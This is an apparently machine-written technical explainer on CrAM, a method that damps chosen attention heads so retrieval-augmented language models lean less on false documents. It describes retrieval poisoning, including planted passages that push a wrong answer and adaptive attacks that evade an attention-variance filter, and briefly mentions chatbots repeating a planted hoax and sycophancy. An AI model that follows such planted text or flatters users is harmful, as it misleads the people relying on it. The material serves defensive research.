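# Damping selected attention heads to reduce a language model's reliance on low-credibility text

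## Attention heads, retrieved documents and copying

A large language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Damping selected attention heads is a technique that makes such a model rely less on parts of its input that are probably false. An attention head is a small unit in the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The technique uses a small set of example questions to find the heads through which false text most affects the answer. When the model answers new questions, the technique weakens those heads' connection to suspect text. The model needs no retraining. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the best-known version, *CrAM* (Credibility-aware Attention Modification).

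### Answering from documents in the prompt

The technique belongs to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using retrieved documents. RAG helps because a model's stored knowledge has gaps and goes out of date. A separate program, the retriever, ranks the documents in a collection by their relevance to the question, and the system puts the top few into the prompt with the question. The model receives the documents and question as one sequence of tokens. A false article about who developed the iPhone is just as relevant to that question as a true one, so the retriever may select either.

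One such article can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Deng and colleagues gave Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, four Wikipedia passages per trivia question, and 64.3% of its answers matched the reference answer exactly. When they added a single false news item, which a GPT-3.5 model had written to support a wrong answer, the score fell to 36.8%. The model had scored 55.7% with no documents, so the false item more than cancelled the benefit of the Wikipedia passages. These were blunt falsehoods, though, because the instructions asked for a text saying that the answer is the wrong one "rather than" the right one.

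Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, found a much smaller effect with subtler false passages. The test used 100 questions about common misconceptions and counted only those that a model could answer correctly unaided, which left 74 for GPT-4o. With three Wikipedia passages in the prompt, GPT-4o got 38% of those 74 wrong. It got 42% wrong when one of the three passages was replaced with a false one, and 57% wrong when all three were false. A single false passage therefore added about three wrong answers to the 28 that GPT-4o gave with Wikipedia passages alone, so an answer that changes after retrieval is not by itself a sign of misinformation. Yigit-Sert suggests that noise and incomplete evidence in the automatically chosen passages are one cause of those 28 errors.

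Commercial chatbots with web search also give mixed results. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* describes a journalist who published a blog post falsely naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, major chatbots repeated the claim as fact. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to popular chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. A plausible reason for the difference is that other pages contradicted the propaganda, but none contradicted the blog post.

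### What an attention head computes

At every token position, a language model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the network adds something to these vectors, and the vector at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next token. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the running vectors as a shared channel that attention heads use, reading from the vectors at some positions and writing their results into the vectors at others. The other main component of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Whatever a document contributes to the answer therefore has to pass through attention heads, which makes them a natural place to intervene.

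A head does its work in two stages. First it decides how much to read from each position. A learned matrix turns the running vector at the current position into a query, and another turns the vector at each position $p$ up to and including the current one into a key. The better the query matches a key, the larger the share of the head's reading that goes to that position:

$$\alpha_p = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_p / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

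Here $q$ is the query, $k_p$ is the key at position $p$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The function on the right, the softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one.

In the second stage the head reads. A third learned matrix produces a value $v_p$ at each position, which holds the content to pass on, and an output matrix $W^O$ brings the mixture of values back to the size of the running vector:

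$$o = \sum_{p} \alpha_p \, v_p W^O$$

The result $o$ is the head's write, the vector that it adds to the model's running state at the current position.

A small example with invented numbers shows both stages. Suppose the prompt has only four tokens: "Google" from a false document, "Apple" from a true one, and "developed" and "by" from the question. The head is at "by", where the model must predict the company. The last two columns show how each position's value, after passing through the output matrix, changes the scores of the two candidate answers.

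| Token | Scaled score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Effect on "Google" | Effect on "Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 7.389 | 0.610 | 4 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 2.718 | 0.225 | 0 | 4 |
| developed | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| by | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 12.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The write therefore raises "Google" by 0.610 × 4 = 2.44 and "Apple" by 0.225 × 4 = 0.90. If this head were the only influence on the prediction, the model would rate "Google" between four and five times as probable as "Apple". A one-point lead in score was enough to produce this difference because the softmax uses exponentials. In a real model, many heads add their writes together, such as the 1,024 in Llama3-8B, and some may raise "Apple" more than "Google".

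Neither formula has a term for whether a passage is true or where it came from. A model could learn keys that reflect these properties, but the architecture does not require it to.

### Copying and induction

The head in the example reads a token in the prompt and raises the probability of that same token in the output. This is called copying. It is very common in language models, and its best-studied form is induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction as a rule for completing patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, and A now appears again, an induction head predicts B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

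Two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text contains "cat sat" and "cat" later appears again. The earlier head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that both attends to the token that followed last time (prefix matching) and raises the probability of whatever token it attends to (copying).

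"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching and copying, and tests for both on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no true or false statements. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again, and this rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". An induction head that completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple" after a true sentence will complete it with "Google" in the same way after a false one.

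In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model repeats a false word from its prompt instead of a fact it has stored. They wrote 10,000 prompts on the pattern "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", using only facts that the model completes correctly when the false sentence is absent. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, still rated the false word above the true one in 96% of cases.

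That figure probably overstates what happens with real documents, which seldom repeat a question word for word. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran the experiment with three sentence templates. Depending on the templates, GPT-2 produced the true word in 10 to 412 of the 10,000 cases when the false sentence and the sentence to be completed shared a template, and in 259 to 2,186 when they did not. The ranges overlap, but the generally higher counts with different templates are what one would expect if matching wording causes much of the copying.

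They also tested whether the heads that counteract copying respond to falsehood or just to repetition, and found that these heads suppress repetition of whatever the prompt asserts, true or false. Strengthening the heads' attention to the copied word made GPT-2 give the true answer far more often when the prompt contained a false sentence, but less often when it contained a true one. With true sentences, the share of true answers fell below 70% at ten times the normal strength. It also fell below 70% for Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, which mostly produced "the" or "also" when it missed the answer.

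Some evidence, however, suggests that attention heads may treat true and false text differently. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models systematically mislabelled examples and looked for late-layer heads that copied the wrong labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between wrongly and correctly labelled prompts across 14 datasets, and barely affected accuracy when the labels were right. They suggest that late layers may encode whether an example is correct, which could allow heads there to respond differently to true and false examples. But the model may also have less need to copy correct labels, because it can often classify the text unaided. Removing copying heads would then barely reduce accuracy on correctly labelled prompts, whether or not those heads respond to truth.

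Prompts can also influence a model without induction. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier matching token from their prompts, so the induction rule had nothing to match, and found that copying weakened but did not disappear. Research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, provides another example. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. None of the ten heads that most strongly carry a user's opinion is among those seven, and the ten carry the opinion even when its wording shares no token with the answer. A false document could presumably work the same way, by describing a wrong answer without naming it.

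Switching copying off altogether would deprive a model of a mechanism it needs to use good documents. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) silenced the induction heads of three small models that had to predict artificial sequences from earlier parts of the prompt. The two smallest fell to chance level and the third lost most of its accuracy, while silencing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. Other copying heads do similar work in ordinary text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), for example, credits retrieval heads with finding facts in long prompts. Stored knowledge is also an imperfect fallback. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes heads that favour the answer in the prompt from heads that favour the memorised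 one, and reports that pushing a model towards the prompt's answer was easier than pushing it back towards memory.

### The method, its data and who can use it

Damping tries to avoid that cost by being selective about both the text and the heads. It has three steps.

1. Score the spans. Each stretch of the prompt, usually one document, receives a credibility score, a number for how likely it is to be free of misinformation. The score comes from outside the method. A span with a poor score is a low-credibility span.
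2. Choose the heads. On example prompts with a known false document and a known wrong answer, an experimenter edits one head at a time and records how far the wrong answer's probability falls. Heads whose attention to the false document raises that probability are susceptible heads, and the method selects from the top of this ranking.
3. Damp their attention. When a new question arrives, the method lowers the chosen heads' attention weights on low-credibility spans and rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to one. All other heads read the whole prompt as before.

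In the four-token example, damping "Google" to zero would increase the weight on "Apple" from 0.225 to 0.576. The write would then raise "Apple" by 2.30 and leave "Google" unchanged.

The method uses data to choose which heads to edit, and with a thousand heads and a hundred questions, some heads will look influential by luck. Deng and colleagues therefore used three separate sets of questions from each of their two question collections. They ranked the heads on a calibration set of 100 questions. They then tried editing different numbers of heads from the top of the ranking and kept the number that worked best on a validation set of another 100. They measured the reported accuracy on a test set of 1,000 further questions. If they had also used the test questions to choose the heads or their number, the accuracy would partly reflect how well the choice suited those particular questions. Kukreja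 and colleagues, who apply a closely related method to irrelevant text, also choose heads on one set of queries and evaluate them on a separate set.

The method requires access to the model's internals. Whoever applies it must read answer probabilities during calibration and overwrite attention weights while the model computes each answer. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and Deng and colleagues worked only with such models: Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. Kukreja and colleagues list the same requirement among the limitations of their own edit, and add that each model needs its own selection of heads. People who use a closed model through a chat window or a programming interface cannot reach the attention weights. The company that runs the model could apply the method on its own servers, but its customers can only change the text they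 send, for instance by leaving out documents with poor scores or by writing the scores into the prompt.

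## What counts as low credibility and who supplies the score

Damping reduces attention to whichever documents have low scores, without checking whether they are true. If someone gave the false article a 10 and the Wikipedia passages a 1, the same edit would push the model towards the false answer. Deng and colleagues assume that good scores are available and study how a model can use them. In practice somebody has to supply those scores, and the sources researchers have tried measure quite different things.

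### Ideal labels and GPT-3.5 ratings

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM with two sets of scores. In what they call the ideal setting, every passage retrieved from Wikipedia gets 10 and every false news item gets 1. These scores depend only on how the experimenters obtained each document, so an outdated or incorrect passage from their December 2018 copy of Wikipedia would still get 10.

In the second setting, GPT-3.5 rates each document's authenticity from 0 to 10. The prompt includes an instruction to judge "based on your internal knowledge" and two worked examples. In the first, a passage that calls Albert Einstein the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0 after a list of its errors. In the second, a passage that correctly names Wilhelm Röntgen gets 10. GPT-3.5 receives each passage without the user's question or the other retrieved documents.

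To measure how well these ratings separate the two kinds of document, Deng and colleagues drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each rating threshold, the curve plots the share of Wikipedia passages that score above it (the true positive rate) against the share of false news items that do (the false positive rate). The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen Wikipedia passage has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false item, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ratings would give 1. GPT-3.5's ratings gave 0.801.

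That is far from perfect for a method that depends on the ranking of documents within a single prompt. If a prompt contains four Wikipedia passages and one false item, and all five are typical of the whole collection, then on average about 0.8 of the four passages will rate below the false item (4 × 0.199). All three models were less accurate with GPT ratings than with ideal labels on both question collections.

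Even 0.801 may overstate how well GPT-3.5 separates false text from true text. The false items are all short pieces in the style of CNN news, written by the same version of GPT-3.5 that rates them, while the genuine documents are all encyclopedia text, so some of the separation could come from style. A stronger rater would probably catch more errors about well-known facts, but its score on this test would still mix the effects of style and truth.

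### From scores to attention

CrAM does not use the scores directly. It first applies min-max normalisation, which stretches the scores in each prompt to fill the range from 0 to 1:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of document $i$ and $S$ is the set of scores for all documents in the prompt. Each token in a document receives that document's normalised score, and tokens outside the documents, such as those in the question, receive 1. In the chosen heads, CrAM multiplies the attention weights by these numbers and rescales them to sum to one, so a document with a normalised score of 0 receives no attention in those heads.

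With ideal labels of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, the formula gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which is what the method needs. A problem arises when every document is good. If four sound passages score 10, 9, 9 and 8, the range is 2, so the passages with a 9 get (9 − 8)/2 = 0.5 and the passage with an 8 gets 0. The edited heads can no longer attend to that last passage, even though the rater considered it very credible. Four poor documents with scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 get the same normalised values, because the formula uses only each score's position within the range.

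An absolute scale, such as dividing each score by 10, behaves differently.

| Scores in the prompt | Min-max | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 |
| 10, 9, 9, 8 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 |
| 10, 9, 9, 8, 1 | 1, 0.89, 0.89, 0.78, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 9, 9, 9, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 |
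| 10, 10, 10, 10 | undefined | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In the third row, adding one terrible document to the four good ones has the odd effect of raising the normalised score of the passage with an 8 from 0 to 0.78. Min-max normalisation works best when the prompt contains a false document, as every prompt in the main CrAM tests did.

The absolute scale reduces attention to good documents less than min-max does. When all the documents are poor, it also shifts attention from them to the question, which min-max cannot do. But it needs a rater that scores consistently from one prompt to the next. If a lenient rater gives the only false document a 7 and the others a 9, as in the fifth row, dividing by 10 has little effect, while min-max removes the false document.

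When all scores are equal, the numerator and denominator of the min-max fraction are both zero, and the published formula doesn't define the result. This happens whenever a prompt has only one document and, under ideal labels, whenever it has no false document. The software therefore needs its own rule. Setting every normalised score to 1 would leave attention unchanged, which seems the sensible choice. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common way to avoid division by zero, would give every document a score of 0 and stop the edited heads from attending to any of them. Deng and colleagues put the reweighting code in a class called `Re_Weighting_Strategy`, which is the first place to check before using CrAM on ordinary prompts.

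### Relevance, memory, agreement and reputation

Credibility is easy to confuse with relevance. A true article about the history of Android is credible but of little use for a question about who developed the iPhone, while the false article about the iPhone is highly relevant. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, keep the two apart. One of their methods ranks each retrieved paragraph by

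$$s = s_{\text{rel}} + \beta \, s_{\text{cred}}$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the relevance score, $s_{\text{cred}}$ is the credibility score of the paragraph's source, and $\beta$ sets how much credibility counts. With $\beta = 1$, a relevant paragraph from a dubious site (0.9 + 0.2) would lose to a marginal one from a good site (0.3 + 0.9). With $\beta = 0.5$ it would win, 1.0 to 0.75. CrAM's normalised score has no relevance term, so a credible but useless passage keeps its full attention weight. One of the comparison prompts that Deng and colleagues used does mix the two ideas, describing the score as a measure of "the relevance and accuracy of the passage".

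A model that rates passages from memory, such as GPT-3.5, can give a low score to a correct passage, such as a report of a recent event, because it contradicts an outdated fact the model has stored. The model may also accept a false claim about an obscure person because it has nothing to compare the claim with. The ratings are therefore likely to be best on familiar facts, where retrieval is least needed.

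Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid the rater's memory by scoring each document on its agreement with the other retrieved documents. They convert the documents into vectors (embeddings) that place texts with similar meanings close together, and assume that an unobserved "true" document lies near most of them. If $e_i$ is the expected squared distance from document $i$ to the true document, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the expected squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$, their model implies $\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j$. Three documents give three such equations, which solve to

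$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right)$$

The credibility score is $1/e_i$. Suppose documents A and B are 2 apart and both are 6 from document C. Then A and B each have $e = 1$ and a score of 1, while C has $e = 5$ and a score of 0.2. Adila and colleagues rescale the scores from several embedding models to between 0 and 1, then average them. They can use the average to scale the attention each document receives.

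This calculation doesn't take into account which documents are true. If A and B are copies of the same false story and C is the correction, A and B still score higher. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, though they expect this to be rare. They also show that documents containing the right answer tend to score higher than distractors. That is encouraging, but a distractor may just be off topic, so the result partly reflects relevance.

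Source reputation is a fourth basis for the score. Ge and colleagues take ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the accuracy and political bias of news outlets. Where an outlet has no rating, one version of their system searches the web for its history, has a language model summarize its background, and uses a trained classifier to turn the summary into a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary readers are not a good substitute. The study's human annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also classified as trustworthy 69.8% of the sources that the website flagged as misleading.

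If a respected newspaper named the wrong winner of a local election, a score based on reputation would be high, and the edited heads would keep attending to the error. GPT-3.5 would probably have no stored answer to compare it with. A score based on agreement would fall if the other retrieved documents named the real winner, but would rise if they had copied the newspaper. The false items in the CrAM experiments raise a similar problem. GPT-3.5 wrote them in the form of CNN news, so a system that scored the apparent outlet might have rated them highly.

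Suppose a tabloid with a poor record is the first to report the right winner. Its reputation score is likely to be the lowest in the prompt, which min-max normalization turns into 0, so the edited heads would no longer attend to the only document that answers the question. Later reports from other outlets would raise a score based on agreement, but not a fixed reputation score.

Partly false documents are even harder to score, because CrAM gives every token in a document the same score. Suppose one sentence in a twenty-sentence article is false. If the score is the probability that a document is free of misinformation, as Deng and colleagues intend, a perfect rater would give the article 0, and CrAM would damp the nineteen true sentences too. A rater that scored the share of true sentences would give it 9.5 out of 10. On an absolute scale, that score would barely damp the false sentence.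 Under min-max normalization, the whole article would still drop to 0 if the other documents scored 10. Scoring each sentence separately would also fit the formula, but it would require a reliable way to rate single sentences. In the GPT-3.5 prompt, the example of a text that scores 0 is also only partly false. It gives the right year for Einstein's prize but the wrong reason.

### Do language models supply a usable signal themselves?

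Research from 2026 suggests that models often respond to a source's identity and writing style, and much less reliably to whether its claims are accurate. This is a reason to use an outside rater rather than rely on the model answering the question to judge which documents to trust.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured how a news outlet's name affects a model's credibility score. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed only the name at the top, using eight British and American outlets. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, whether the page was a credible, trustworthy news source. The score was the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". *The New York Times* scored 6.32, or about 550 to 1 for "Yes". The *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, scored −4.59, or about 100 to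 1 for "No".

The ranking closely matched the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but it covered only eight outlets, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. Some individual placements were clearly wrong. The model gave the *Daily Mail* a positive score of 1.48 and ranked it above the *Daily Mirror*, while the website rates the *Mail* as low in credibility and the *Mirror* higher.

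Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of the articles with the same facts, one well sourced and one full of warning signs. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing, and a trusted name on a poorly sourced article still produced a "Yes". They interpret this as reputation overriding evidence. But they asked the model about the news source, which partly invites an answer based on the name. The result is good evidence that the model has stored something like a reputation list, but weaker evidence about how it would weigh a false article when answering a factual question.

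Turkish verb endings can also reveal sensitivity to sources. Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense endings, -DI for events they treat as established and -mIş for those they have inferred or heard about. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that cited either a trustworthy source, such as a text message from the city council, or a doubtful one, such as the lady next door. They used -DI in 48.5% of answers and -mIş in 23.1% when the source was trustworthy, compared with 36.5% and 33.9% when it was doubtful.

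Ten language models did not show this pattern consistently. When the source was doubtful, Gemma-3-27B-IT's share of -DI among answers that used either ending fell from 98.5% to 88.9%, a smaller shift than in humans but in the same direction. Orbita-v0.1's share rose from 67.5% to 81.5%. Most of the rest showed no clear effect, and one never produced a usable answer. This is only weak evidence that the models don't represent trust in a source, because several were small and a model could in principle represent it without expressing it in a verb ending.

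*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models check content. It gave six models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4) a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source, an analyst, gave either a bare claim, a sound method with valid statistics, or the same method with impossible statistics. In one case the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly sixty times as wide as the one reported.

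Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure. In one exchange, the others averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspiciously tight, then estimated 52–55%, which is an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91.

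Valid statistics made the analyst more influential than a description of the method alone did. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. When the researchers asked which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for an analyst who gave a bare claim.

Yet most of the models could spot the problem when they saw the claim alone and were told to review its statistics. All six identified the narrow interval in at least 95% of reviews. They did much worse on an impossible significance level in a marketing example, where the best model identified the flaw in 23% of reviews. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so whether a model objects to a document would be a poor credibility score.

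Telling the models to check the numbers had limited benefit. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because every model that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones. Their figures show a somewhat more selective effect for two models. A checklist naming the exact tests cut Opus 4.5's SPI by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones, and cut GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. But the checklist required knowing in advance which kind of error to look for.

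They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. Each probe was trained on one subject area and tested on another. Probes for whether the method sounded appropriate transferred well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. When the model had four sources to combine, probes for whether the numbers were possible had AUCs of only 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance.

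With the claim alone, the equivalent figures for the numbers were 0.87 and 0.88. These figures count a consistently wrong probe as a success because its answers could be reversed, but anyone using the probe to score credibility would need labelled examples to tell when to reverse them. Still, the contrast suggests that a model asked to rate documents should be shown one at a time, as Deng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

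### Attention as a warning sign

Attention might reveal a false document, since a passage must influence the model unusually strongly to overturn an answer that nine others support. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to filter out poisoned passages, which an attacker plants to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The filter averages the attention from the answer's tokens over all heads and layers, totals it for each passage, and converts the totals to percentages. The variance of these percentages is high if one passage receives far more attention than the others. The filter removes the passage with the largest percentage and repeats the process until the variance falls below a threshold or it has removed the maximum number of passages an attacker is assumed to have planted.

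For example, if one of ten passages receives 28% of the attention and the others 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36. This is above the threshold of 26.2 that Choudhary and colleagues estimated from clean prompts, so the filter removes that passage. If one passage receives 19% and the others 9% each, the variance is 9 and the filter keeps all ten.

To test the signal, they compared a clean set of passages with a poisoned set for the same question and guessed that the set with the higher variance was poisoned. The guess was right 78% of the time on average, against 50% by chance, counting only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system. In the worst undefended case, with Llama 2, attacks succeeded 88.2% of the time, and the full filter cut this to between 1.6% and 5%, depending on how many tokens in each passage it counted. With a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model, the success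 rate of the same kind of attack fell from 49.6% to between 10.3% and 25.6%. The filter lowered accuracy on clean prompts by an average of 4–6%.

The filter measures a passage's influence, and a true passage can be influential too. If only one retrieved passage contains the right answer, it may attract the most attention and be removed by the filter. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two good passages support the right answer and that poisoned passages are a minority. They also say that attention weights are a rough proxy for influence, not a causal measure. Damping scores based on their signal would depend on the same assumptions.

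Detection also weakens when an attacker adapts the poisoned text to avoid the filter, and up to 35% of these attacks succeeded. Choudhary and colleagues regard this as an extreme case, because the adapted attacks needed full access to the system and a lot of computation for each question. They tested the attacks on only 20 questions per dataset, so the 35% figure is rough.

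## How susceptible heads are found on a calibration set

Even perfect credibility scores don't identify which heads to edit. Deng and colleagues hypothesize that some heads contribute much more than others to the wrong answers that false documents cause, and they test each head separately.

### The effect of editing one head

A calibration example consists of a question, several good documents, one false document and the wrong answer that the false document supports. For example, the question might be who developed the iPhone, and the false document might be an article that names Google. The procedure for a single head has four steps.

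1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probability of "Google", $P_0$.
2. Give the false article a credibility score of 0 and every other document a 1, and apply the attention edit to one head only.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again and record the new probability of "Google", $P_1$.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first:

$$\text{IE}_h = P_0 - P_1$$

The result is the indirect effect of head $h$. A positive value means the head's attention to the false article contributed to the wrong answer.

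These scores stop the edited head from attending to the false article from any token position, so the edit also changes the head's output at the tokens of the question and later documents.

During this search, the experimenter can append the wrong answer to the prompt and read off its probability, without having the model write an answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, if "Sergey" has a probability of 0.6 and "Brin" has a probability of 0.9 after "Sergey", the whole name has a probability of 0.54.

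Deng and colleagues repeat the measurement for every head on the 100 calibration examples, average each head's effects, and sort the heads from largest average to smallest. Here is the same calculation with invented numbers for three heads and two questions.

| Probability of the wrong answer | No edit | Head A edited | Head B edited | Head C edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
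| Question 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Average indirect effect | | 0.115 | 0.110 | −0.030 |

Head A ranks first only because of its large effect on question 1. Head B makes the wrong answer more likely on both questions and would probably overtake A with more examples, so the method needs to average over many. Varying the number of calibration examples changed CrAM's final accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Head C has a negative effect, so the wrong answer becomes more likely when the head no longer attends to the false article. It could be a head that suppresses repetition, like those Campregher and colleagues found in GPT-2.

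The average gives some questions much more weight than others. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible and a head adds one point to the wrong answer's logit. Removing that point lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.27, but from 0.99 only to 0.973. The first drop is about fourteen times as large. Questions on which the false document has made the model almost certain of the wrong answer therefore have little influence on the ranking, although they arguably matter most. Questions on which the document had hardly any effect also have little influence, because an edit cannot lower a probability of 0.02 by more than 0.02.

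The indirect effect also doesn't measure whether an edit makes the right answer more likely. An edit that moves probability from "Google" to "Samsung" scores as well as one that moves it to "Apple", the right answer. Only the later validation step can detect the difference, because it measures accuracy.

Deng and colleagues publish their head rankings with the code. In one entry, head 14 in layer 30 of Llama3, which has 32 layers, has an average indirect effect of 0.508 on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. If this is a change in probability, as the formula implies, then stopping that head from reading the false document lowered the wrong answer's probability by an average of 51 percentage points, which would be a remarkable amount for one of the model's 1,024 heads. The description of the file gives no unit, so the number may be on another scale,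 such as percentages or logarithms. Comparing effect sizes across models therefore requires checking the scale in the code first.

### Where the indirect effect comes from

The term "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's influence passes through a particular intermediate step. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this applies to language models. The cause is a change somewhere in the computation, the intermediate steps are components such as attention heads, and the outcome is any measurable feature of the output. In CrAM, the indirect effect estimates how much of the false document's influence on the answer passes through a head's attention to that document.

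CrAM adapts its measurement from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to locate where a model recalls a fact. Their method compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first, the model runs normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the model needed. The increase in probability from the second run to the third is the vector's indirect effect.

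Unlike Meng and colleagues, Deng and colleagues edit a head's attention rather than an internal vector, and they measure the wrong answer rather than the right one. CrAM also removes one piece from an intact computation, whereas Meng and colleagues damage the whole computation and then repair one piece.

This reversal matters when two heads do the same job. Suppose two heads both carry "Google" from the false article, and either one alone is enough to produce the wrong answer. A repair test would show a large effect for each head, because restoring either one brings "Google" back, but a removal test would show a small effect, because the other head still carries it. CrAM uses a removal test, so it can underrate heads that duplicate each other.

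### How many heads to edit

To choose how many of the ranked heads to edit, Deng and colleagues start with the number of heads that have a positive average effect and try multiples of that number on the validation questions. In Llama3-8B, the effects roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the heads should have a positive effect, which gives a starting number of around 500.

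Their chart of accuracy against the number of edited heads, for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, supports this estimate. The numbers on its axis are round, such as 100, 200 and 300, except for 559, 894 and the total of 1,024. Since 1.6 × 559 is 894.4, most likely 559 heads had a positive effect and 894 was one of the multiples, perhaps the one that did best in validation. CrAM would then edit 55% or 87% of the model's heads, which is too many to be a small group of specialised heads.

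Zero is also a weak threshold. About half of the heads with no real effect will still have a slightly positive average by chance. The 559 heads that passed are only 47 more than half of the total, so many of them may have passed by chance.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the number of edited heads was close to zero or 1,024, and changed little in between. Deng and colleagues explain that the heads' effects follow a bell curve. In their account, most heads have effects near zero, so editing hundreds more of these makes little difference, while the few at either end have large effects. Llama3-8B answered 16.0% of the Natural Questions test set exactly right with no heads edited, 36.9% with the chosen heads edited, and 22.4% with all heads edited.

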